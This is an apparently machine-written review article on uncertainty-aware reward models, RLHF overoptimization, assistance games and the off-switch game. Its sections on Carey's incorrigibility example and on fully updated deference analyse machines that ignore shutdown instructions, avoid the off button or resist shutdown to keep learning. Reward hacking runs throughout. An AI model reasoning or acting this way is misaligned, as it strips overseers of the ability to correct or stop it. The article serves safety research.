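# Uncertainty-aware reward models: ensembles, Bayesian methods and the uncertainty that assistance games require

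## Reward models, overoptimization and the case for uncertainty

A reward model is a neural network that scores how much people would like a language model's response. Developers train it on human judgments, usually about which of two responses is better, and then train a language model to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. An ordinary reward model returns only a score for each response, while an uncertainty-aware reward model also estimates how wrong that score might be.

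Researchers became interested in uncertainty-aware reward models for two different reasons. Engineers noticed that a language model trained hard enough against a learned score exploits the score's errors, and they hoped to discount the score wherever it was unreliable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had a broader aim. He and his colleagues argued that a machine that stays uncertain about what people want has a reason to ask them and to accept their correction. It isn't clear that a reward model built for the engineers' purpose will also serve this one.

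### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model trained to predict internet text, into the instruction-following InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, across some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team further trained GPT-3 to write responses that the reward model scored highly. The model being trained in this last step is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever selects the actions.

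A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. To turn comparisons into scores, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It ties the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ to the difference between their rewards:

p(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Under this formula, raters split evenly between two responses with equal rewards. A response with a one-point lead is preferred in 73% of judgments, and one with a three-point lead in 95%. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only differences between rewards affect these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. The formula also allows for disagreement among raters, which is useful because Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one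 another only about 73% of the time.

The learned score is imperfect, and a policy trained against it may drift towards odd responses that the reward model scores wrongly. The usual guard is a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy π and the reference model π_ref that it started as, it is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two models coincide. Training then maximizes

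average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the price of moving away. The ideal solution takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r(y)/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. When β is small, modest differences in learned reward become large differences in probability, and modest errors in the reward do too.

Best-of-n selection has a similar effect without further training the policy. The developer samples n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. This shifts the output by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n−1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely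 responses, one good and one bad. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is a close approximation when each response is so improbable that n samples rarely repeat, as is usual with long texts.

### Overoptimization

Training against a learned score nearly always raises that score. True quality also rises at first, but then often falls. Researchers call this overoptimization, or reward hacking, and treat it as an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

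Measuring overoptimization requires judging true quality at many points during optimization, and paying people for that many judgments is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a "gold" reward model, whose scores stood in for true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

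The gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and R for the gain in gold reward, Gao and colleagues fitted one curve for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α governs the early gains and β governs how quickly errors erode them (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, and beyond that the selected responses are worse than unselected ones. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The researchers who proposed it acknowledge that it cannot be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n curve is better supported. They chose its form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment that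 went up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they held up better under optimization. Training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. But it fits how a KL penalty works, because the penalty increases with distance at the same rate whether or not the reward model's training data covers the new responses.

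If the proxy equaled the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would not fall. Selecting for a high proxy score would select partly for noise, so each extra point of proxy reward would bring, on average, only Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points of gold reward, or half a point if the variances were equal. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score mostly to responses that lie outside the range of the training data. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for example, a reward model will go on favoring length well past the point where it helps. This explanation is an interpretation of the curves, not a measurement, but it is the main reason to think that uncertainty estimates could help. If the decline begins where the data run out, a reward model that detected the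 lack of data could limit optimization there and nowhere else.

Later researchers have reused the gold-and-proxy test many times. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) made the test more realistic by flipping a quarter of the labels, since human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time. But even with these labels, the gold reward model is still a neural network, and a proxy may resemble it in ways that the proxy does not resemble a person. The test also can't detect cases where raters' choices fail to reflect what they really want.

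Collecting more comparisons raises the achievable gain only slowly, at least when developers choose the pairs without regard to what earlier answers revealed. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, which assumes that pairs are chosen this way, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, optimizing further does not raise this gain. If the law holds exactly, doubling the gain requires raising M to its fourth power, from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Their experiments barely distinguish this law from growth in proportion to log M, under which squaring M would double the gain, but they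 do rule out growth as fast as the square root of M.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a host has offered a regular guest tea or coffee on a hundred evenings, and the guest has chosen coffee on sixty of them. The host can't say what the guest will choose tonight, and another hundred evenings would hardly help, because the guest's choice varies. If a stranger arrives and the host knows only that sixty percent of people in the town drink coffee, the host's best guess at the chance of coffee is again sixty percent. But the stranger may have drunk only tea for years, and the host could find out by asking one question.

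The uncertainty about the regular guest is aleatoric, which means it comes from noise inherent in the data. The uncertainty about the stranger is epistemic, which means it comes from a model's lack of knowledge and shrinks as data accumulate. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) give these usual definitions in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*.

An ordinary reward model expresses only aleatoric uncertainty. When the Bradley-Terry formula gives one response a 60 percent chance of being preferred over another, that figure describes how raters would split between the two, assuming the fitted rewards are correct. Training produces a single set of weights, which assigns each response a single reward, with no indication of whether the response resembles thousands of training examples or none. To represent epistemic uncertainty, a developer needs to consider several possible reward functions. One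 option is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained for the same task, whose disagreement measures the uncertainty. Another is a posterior, the probability distribution over possible rewards given the evidence. A cruder substitute is to measure how far a response lies from the training data.

The 2022 experiments suggest that epistemic uncertainty is the kind that matters for overoptimization. The gold model labeled every pair without noise, so the proxies' training data contained no rater disagreement, yet the policy still overoptimized against them. But lack of data can't fully explain the proxies' errors. A small proxy may be unable to represent a much larger gold model however many comparisons it is trained on, and a distribution over small networks could fail to reflect that error at all.

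### Assistance games

Russell's argument starts from the assistance game, a two-player game in which a machine maximizes a human's reward without being told what that reward is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) defines this game formally. A human and a robot act in a shared environment, and at each step both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and a parameter θ that encodes what the human wants. The human observes θ, but the robot has only a prior probability distribution over it, which it updates by watching the human.

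An example from the same work shows how a shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without either goal being written into the game. A human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. We can assume that the robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A human with θ = 0.52 slightly prefers paperclips and, working alone, would make two of them, worth 1.04. A robot that treats this as expert behavior concludes that θ is above one half and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, their own items are worth 0.04 less, but a robot that understands this as a signal that θ is near one half makes 50 of each, worth 50.

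Russell put the philosophy behind this into three principles in the book *Human Compatible* (2019), and restates them in the chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. The machine has one objective, which is to realize human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the outset, the machine does not know for certain what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior is the ultimate source of evidence about them.

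The second principle matters most for safety. A machine that may be mistaken about its objective has something to gain from letting a person overrule it, as the off-switch game shows formally. But assistance games are hard to play well. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version, a decade after the original definition. Over the long run, these algorithms guarantee about 63% of the reward of the best joint strategy. The paper also shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more. The guarantee depends on the human following a prescribed algorithm, which real people can't be expected to do.

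### Where RLHF departs from the principles

Ordinary RLHF estimates a reward function once and then optimizes it as if it were known. It partly follows the third principle, because its evidence comes from human behavior in the form of comparisons. But it collects that evidence before training the policy and reduces it to a single reward function, which doesn't record what the data left uncertain. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that rewarding an assistant for highly rated single responses gives it little reason to keep several interpretations of a request in mind, or to ask which one the user meant.

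Developers can repeat the process, as Ouyang and colleagues note, by collecting fresh comparisons on the current policy, fitting a new reward model and training again. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that moving the policy a total distance d in k such rounds, instead of one, adds βd log k to the final gold reward. But each round still trains the policy as if the current reward estimate were correct, and the developers, rather than the policy, decide when to consult people and about what.

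In principle, giving the reward model a good measure of its own uncertainty would be enough to deal with overoptimization. Suppose the learned score were the exact average of the true reward over a correct posterior. Aouad and colleagues use the fact that, for any policy making choices based on the same data, the true reward would then equal the score on average, so raising the score could not lower the true reward in expectation. In practice, developers have only approximations to that posterior, and many add pessimism as a precaution, through an uncertainty penalty that lowers the reward where the reward model is uncertain.

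Uncertainty about the objective leads a machine to defer to people only if it can still learn something from them. Russell points out that when no further evidence about the objective can arrive, the machine should maximize the reward averaged over the possible objectives, so it behaves exactly like a machine that is certain of that average. A policy trained against a very well calibrated reward model might therefore avoid every exploit and still never ask anyone a question.

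So for any attempt to give a machine uncertainty about its reward, we should ask whether the uncertainty curbs overoptimization and whether it leads the machine to defer to people or seek information from them.

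## The off-switch game: how uncertainty leads a machine to defer

A machine with almost any goal has some reason to keep itself running, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what would make a machine leave its off switch alone. They modeled the problem as a game in which each player makes one decision, and found that uncertainty about the reward can lead the machine to leave the switch alone, provided it also expects people to know better than it does.

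### Why a robot would let a human decide

A robot is considering an act that has some value U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, which yields U. Disabling the off switch and then acting falls under this option.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, by proposing the act and waiting. The human then either allows the act, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

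Both players receive the same payoff, as in any assistance game, so the robot puts no separate value on staying on.

Suppose the human is rational, and allows the act exactly when U is at least zero. Deferring then yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is to say max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Averaging over the robot's beliefs gives

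E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. So deferring is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the act being good and some to it being bad. Even a robot that is 99.9% sure the act is good does slightly better by letting a rational human check.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to a theorem in decision theory that free information never hurts a decision maker who can use it well. Here the information is the human's choice. If the human pressed the switch at random, the choice would reveal nothing about U, and the robot could do no better by deferring than by deciding for itself whether to act or switch off. The robot therefore gains from deferring only if it models the human's choices as depending on U.

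### A worked example

Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.6 to U = 10 and 0.4 to U = −8. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A rational human would allow the action if U = 10 and block it if U = −8, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The extra 3.2 is the expected harm that deferring avoids.

But people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the act is good or bad, deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 3.2e, or 6 − 9.2e. It beats acting only while e is below 3.2/9.2, or about 0.35. This limit falls sharply as the robot becomes more confident that the act is good:

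| | 0.6 confident | 0.99 confident |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2.8 | 9.82 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a rational human | 6 | 9.9 |
| Defer to a human who errs with probability e | 6 − 9.2e | 9.9 − 9.98e |
| Deferring beats acting while e is below | 0.35 | 0.008 |

When a robot is 0.99 confident that an act is good, a human who errs one time in a hundred is already too unreliable to defer to. In 10,000 such decisions, the human would wrongly block about 99 good acts and rightly block about 99 bad ones, so an act the human objects to is equally likely to be good or bad. Since a good act gains 10 and a bad one loses 8, the robot does better to go ahead. At 0.6 confidence, an objection from a human who errs one time in ten lowers the expected value of the act from 2.8 to about −5.4, so the robot does better to defer.

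The robot therefore defers less as it learns. Once it is certain of U, it gains nothing by deferring to a rational human and loses by deferring to one who isn't. Not deferring can be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is nearly certain what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of it, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

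They also studied a more realistic kind of error, in which the human rarely makes mistakes when much is at stake. The human allows the act with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)) (here e is the base of natural logarithms), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 5 in the example above, the human would wrongly block the good act 12% of the time and wrongly allow the bad one 17% of the time. Deferring would be worth about 4.7, still well above 2.8. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the advantage of deferring is

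σ² × (average sensitivity of the human's choice to U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot)

The subtracted term is the loss that would result if the human overruled the robot at random. The other term is the robot's gain from the human's choices tracking U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty.

Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies can make it less useful. Suppose the evidence justifies 0.99 confidence, but the developers build the robot to be only 0.6 confident. It will defer to a human who errs one time in ten. Calculated with the 0.99 estimate, this lowers the average payoff from 9.82 to 8.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in a version where the robot receives a noisy signal of the human's preference. The value to the human was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the true posterior. More uncertainty made the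 robot defer more but behave less usefully, and this loss grew with the number of acts the robot had to choose from.

### Pessimism and deference

An uncertainty penalty uses the same kind of belief differently. Under the most pessimistic rule, the robot judges each option by its worst possible result. Acting could yield −8, so the robot never acts, even at 0.99 confidence. Deferring to a human who might err could also yield −8, so the robot switches itself off instead. (If the human could not err, deferring and switching off would tie at 0.) A milder rule subtracts one standard deviation from the average result. At 0.6 confidence, this gives acting a score of about −6, so the robot still does not act.

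These rules prevent the harm, but they also give up most of what the robot could have achieved by asking. Asking is valuable because the human can tell the good case from the bad one. A penalty doesn't account for that ability, so it lowers the estimated value of acting without raising that of asking. A policy trained on penalized rewards will tend to choose a safer response, and will ask a question only if the reward model happens to score questions highly.

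### Which human errors matter

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) generalized the game to any belief about U and let the human's reliability depend on whether the act is good or bad. The robot's choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the act is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the probability that the human chooses correctly in each case. Acting is better than deferring when the expected good that the human would block exceeds the expected harm that the human would prevent.

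Under this condition, only false alarms can give the robot a reason to bypass the human. Suppose the human in the worked example always allows good acts but misses bad ones with probability m. Deferring is worth 6 − 3.2m, which never falls below the 2.8 from acting, even if the human misses every danger. Now suppose the human stops every bad act but also blocks good ones with probability b. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − b), so the robot does better to bypass the human once b exceeds about 0.53.

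In these versions of the game, the robot's belief is given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the robot learns its belief from comparisons, much as a reward model does. The human has private tastes, for example in risotto, and sends the robot a list of choices between recipes. The robot computes a posterior over the human's tastes and decides whether to use a new recipe, keep the old one or defer. Benavoli and colleagues proved that if the human's choices are noisy, a robot without uncertainty never defers.

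They illustrated this with 1,000 simulated humans, each of whom made 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's tastes, as an ordinary reward model does, never deferred. Robots that kept a posterior deferred in some cases, and the accuracy of their approximation made little difference, which suggests that a rough posterior can be enough. But the simulated tastes came from the family of functions that the robot's model assumed, so the experiment didn't test a robot whose assumptions were wrong.

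Benavoli and colleagues also considered the case where communicating with the human carries a penalty. A robot with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a rational human, and an uncertain robot defers only when the human's decision is worth more than the penalty. In the worked example with a rational human, the robot will accept a penalty of up to 3.2 for asking when it is 0.6 confident, but only up to 0.08 when it is 0.99 confident. Interrupting a busy person will quickly reach the second limit.

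The way developers collect comparisons may make people look less reliable than they are. Raters usually have to pick one of two responses, even when they can't rank them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person forced to choose between options they find incomparable will look irrational to the robot, because they may choose differently the next time. The guarantee that the robot should always defer to a rational human then no longer applies. The paper recommends letting people decline to choose and building models that can represent incomplete preferences.

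### When the robot has information that the human lacks

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot may be right not to defer even to a perfectly rational human.

In their main example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

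| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the human can't tell whether the code is legacy or modern. The human's best policy is to allow it on version 2.0 and block it on 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and defers only with modern code, the average payoff rises to 1.75. This is because the human then knows that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks, and the assistant can lose at most 1 by acting alone.

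Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is still optimal if the human knows everything the assistant knows. The assistant never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can reduce deference. In one variant of the example, more precise knowledge of the operating system raises the best average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant achieves this by deferring less. Letting the assistant send the human a limited message can also reduce deference, but always deferring becomes optimal again if the assistant can report everything it has observed.

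This is relevant to language models because a model that has read a long document or run a program may know things about its answer that the person judging the answer doesn't. Greater uncertainty about the person's preferences doesn't remove this gap in knowledge.

### When the robot's beliefs leave out the truth

The case for deference also assumes that the robot's uncertainty covers the real possibilities. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when a programming error breaks this assumption. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original form of the assistance game.

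In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky act is worth either 2 or −50. The programmers have a 10% chance of having made a sign error, which would make the robot believe that the risky act is worth 2 + 52θ. With the error, the robot is still uncertain about θ and treats the human's instructions as evidence about it. But it believes that the risky act is worth either 2 or 54, both more than the safe act, so nothing the human says about θ can change its decision, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. The sign error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, each with a payoff of −50. These cases lower the expected payoff by 2.5, and since the payoff is never more than 2, the game has a negative expected value whatever the human does.

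Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown instruction restores an expected value of 0.9 only if the robot cannot avoid situations in which the human can give the instruction. A faulty robot will avoid them if it can. Carey tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward made it shut down even when it was working properly. A reward that exactly matched what the robot expected to lose by shutting down worked only if avoiding the button carried a small penalty. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify and that keeps working when the rest of the design contains mistakes.

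*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether obedience should depend in this way on what the machine infers. Smitha Milli and colleagues had proved in 2017 that a robot with a correct posterior does at least as well on average as an obedient one if it departs from human orders when its beliefs favor doing so. Carey accepts the theorem but denies that programmers can count on the posterior being correct. Both are right, so the question for any real system is how far its posterior can be trusted. A reward model can fail in the same way as Carey's robot. If every plausible reward function under its posterior ranks a bad response above a better one, the posterior will contain no uncertainty about which response to choose.

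### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI, raised an objection that applies even to a machine that learns exactly as its designers intended. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* gives the example of a machine that considers three utility functions equally likely to be correct. When the machine starts to pursue one of them, its programmers move towards the off switch, and it infers that one of the other two must be correct.

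Suppose the best outcome the machine could bring about under the right function is worth 1, and people left to themselves would achieve 0.7. Suppose also that a wrong guess is worth nothing and a compromise between the two remaining functions is worth 0.5. Guessing between them is then worth 0.5 too. Shutting down and leaving matters to people is worth 0.7, which is better than either. But the machine could also prevent the shutdown, keep studying people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that one, which is worth nearly 1. A machine that foresees this option has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

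Making people's preferences impossible to learn by observation would not keep the machine deferential. The machine defers because it expects people to act on the right reward function, and if they do, their behavior reveals that function. If their behavior revealed nothing, the machine would have no reason to defer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in their original paper. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. They noted that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats the lack of such sources as a condition for deference, along with calibrated uncertainty and informative human interventions.

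Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) prints parts of an exchange in which Russell replies to Yudkowsky (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley). Russell argues that "keep observing" is an act that the robot can propose. Unless the robot is certain what the human will decide, it does better to give the human a chance to object. If it is certain that further observation is harmless, there is nothing to worry about. Russell adds that a machine will become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers gave every better goal a prior probability of zero. If the designers omitted the exact truth but included a goal that delivers 99.9% of the attainable value, people would still probably be far better off than without the machine.

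Yudkowsky answers that the machine stops learning when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, even if it is still uncertain. It then pursues the average of the goals it still considers possible. He expects that, for any prior anyone now knows how to write down, this average would be disastrously far from human values.

Russell's first reply relies on the theorem about rational humans, so it is weaker when people make mistakes. In the worked example, a robot that could learn U by watching, without losing any payoff, would eventually earn 6, while a robot that deferred to a fallible human would earn 6 − 9.2e. The human might also forbid the watching by mistake, so the robot has a reason not to ask permission to watch either. The objection therefore refutes the idea that uncertainty guarantees deference at every stage. Whether the eventual loss of deference is dangerous depends on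 whether the machine's prior includes something close to what people want, and Carey's argument depended on the same condition.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) partly supports Russell's side. A shutdown request is credible evidence that something is wrong, so a machine that cares about human preferences should expect worse results if it carries on after one. Because a catastrophe would be so bad, many such machines would want to shut down. The argument is less reassuring about a machine that cares little about those preferences or badly misunderstands them.

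Other researchers would rather not make obedience depend on the machine's beliefs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward, maximized in the usual way, can satisfy all the standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment of a certain class. It proposes separate rewards in a strict order of priority, with safety ranked above the task. Benavoli and colleagues likewise give the shutdown instruction absolute priority over everything else the robot is asked to do. Such designs could keep a machine obedient after it had stopped learning, but unlike uncertainty, they don't give it a reason to ask questions.

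### What a machine needs in order to defer

In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues argued that assistance games are a better model for building helpful machines than methods such as RLHF. As Garber and colleagues summarize it, assistance uses a single policy both to learn about the reward and to act on it, so useful behavior such as active learning can emerge without anyone programming it.

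Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a hotel and then boards a flight. The assistant doesn't know whether the user would rather stay near the beach or the station. A system that finishes learning a reward before it acts has to book its best guess. An assistant that expects the user to answer after landing can reserve a refundable room in each place and ask then.

To behave like this, or like the robot in the off-switch game, a machine needs three things:

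1. The agent that acts must itself hold a belief over possible rewards. In RLHF, any such belief belongs to the reward model, and the policy receives only a score.
2. The agent must anticipate that a human will respond later, and that the response will depend on what the human wants. Standard RLHF rewards only single responses.
3. The agent must be able to choose between asking, waiting and acting. Best-of-n selection offers only a choice between finished responses.

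Better uncertainty estimates alone provide none of these. To earn the 6 for asking in the worked example, a policy needs training in which someone answers its question and it then acts on the answer. Laidlaw and colleagues built their assistant, AssistanceZero, around this kind of interaction.

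## Inverse reward design and Bayesian REX: reward posteriors before language models

In the off-switch game, the robot starts with a belief about what the human wants. Anyone who builds such a robot has to compute that belief from evidence. Researchers first did this in grid worlds, video games and driving simulators, where the evidence was an engineer's handwritten reward function or a ranking of recorded games.

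### A hand-written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward function works when she tests it on maps of dirt and grass, but it has no penalty for lava, which she never considered. When the robot meets lava, it will drive straight through if it follows the reward function literally.

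Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward function as a proxy, or stand-in, for what she really wants. The robot assumes that she was likely to write a given proxy to the extent that it produced good behavior in the environment where she tested it. Rewards here are weighted sums of features, such as the number of grass cells crossed. If w is the list of true weights, w̃ the list Alice wrote and M the training environment, the likelihood is

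P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β · w·φ̃)

where φ̃ lists the average feature counts that the robot would collect in M by optimizing w̃. The product w·φ̃ is therefore the true reward of the behavior that Alice's proxy produces in training, and β expresses how good a designer the robot takes her to be. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where P(w) is the prior. Z(w) adds up exp(β · w·φ′) over every proxy Alice could have written, with φ′ standing for the feature counts that each would produce. Dividing by it stops the robot from favoring weights merely because they make all behavior look good.

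The training maps contain no lava, so the lava count is zero in φ̃ and in every φ′, and the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is as wide as its prior, even though Alice's proxy has narrowed the posteriors for dirt and grass. The robot is rightly uncertain about lava because the calculation accounts for which maps Alice tested her reward on.

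### Planning for the worst case

A robot with a wide posterior can still walk into the lava if it maximizes average reward. Suppose an unfamiliar cell lies on a shortcut that saves 2 points, and the posterior gives equal probability to the cell being worth −10, like lava, or +10, like a pot of gold. The shortcut is worth 2 on average, so the robot takes it, as the literal robot does.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot plan for the worst case. It samples several sets of weights from the posterior, finds each path's lowest reward under any of them, and chooses the path for which that reward is highest. In the example, the shortcut's worst case is −8, so the robot goes around.

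This rule needed two refinements. Taking the worst case separately at each step worked much better than taking it once for the whole path, probably because the robot has only a limited sample of weights, and a single set in that sample rarely combines the worst value for every type of terrain. The rule also needs a reference point, because only differences between rewards are meaningful. If one of two actions is defined to have zero reward under all weights, its worst case is zero, and the robot chooses it unless the other action is better under every sampled weight. Defining the other action as zero reverses the bias. Among the reference points tested, the average feature counts from training worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training map. Reward models trained on comparisons have an equally arbitrary zero, so applying a worst-case rule to them also requires choosing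 a reference point.

### The Lavaland experiment

The team tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world whose training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In the two simplest versions, the robot had features that identified the terrain. One version had a feature for lava, as in Alice's case. The other simulated reward hacking with two sensors. On the test maps, one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. Because the sensors had always agreed in training, the robot could not tell from the proxy which one Alice cared about, so the posterior covered both possibilities. Worst-case planning then sent the robot to a target that both sensors recognized. A reward model faces a similar ambiguity when its training data never separate a response's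 length from its quality.

Two harder versions removed the terrain features and gave each cell 50 noisy measurements instead. The designer wanted to assign rewards of 1 to the target, 0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass. In one version, the designer fitted a linear function of the raw measurements to these rewards. In the other, the designer trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, then gave each label its reward.

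Robots that used inverse reward design reliably avoided lava in the simple versions, while robots that treated the proxy as the true reward often did not. The results were similar with raw measurements, even though the robots had been given no concept of lava. Both kinds of robot did worse with the classifier. It has to mislabel lava as one of its three categories, and a lava cell labeled as the target attracts the robot.

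These results support the inference more than they support the assumption about designers. No person wrote a reward function for the experiment; the team drew the proxies at random in the simple versions and used fixed ones in the harder versions. In a review published by the machine learning conference NIPS (2017), a reviewer called the test problems simple toys and asked for a trial in which a human supplies the reward. The model also treats Alice's mistakes as random, whereas a real designer may repeat the same mistake everywhere.

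Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as it avoids lava. A robot that is cautious but does not defer to its designer can miss good outcomes in this way, and they expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to using the posterior well.

### Bayesian REX

Inverse reward design requires computing how the robot would behave under many different rewards, which is feasible on a small grid. But in a video game, finding the best behavior for a single candidate reward can take hours of training. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) avoided this step in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* by using Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX).

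The evidence was 12 recordings of mediocre play in an Atari game, ranked from worst to best, which produced 66 pairwise comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each comparison from the total rewards of the two recordings. Evaluating a candidate reward function only requires adding up the rewards in these recordings, without training a player or running the game.

Brown and colleagues also restricted which parts of the reward network could vary. They first trained a network to turn each moment of the game into 64 numerical features. Its training tasks included ranking the recordings, predicting the next moment, inferring which button the player had pressed, and reconstructing the screen. They then froze everything except the last layer, so the reward at each moment became a weighted sum of the features. Each recording's features can be summed once and stored, after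 which computing the total rewards of all 12 recordings under new weights takes only 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications.

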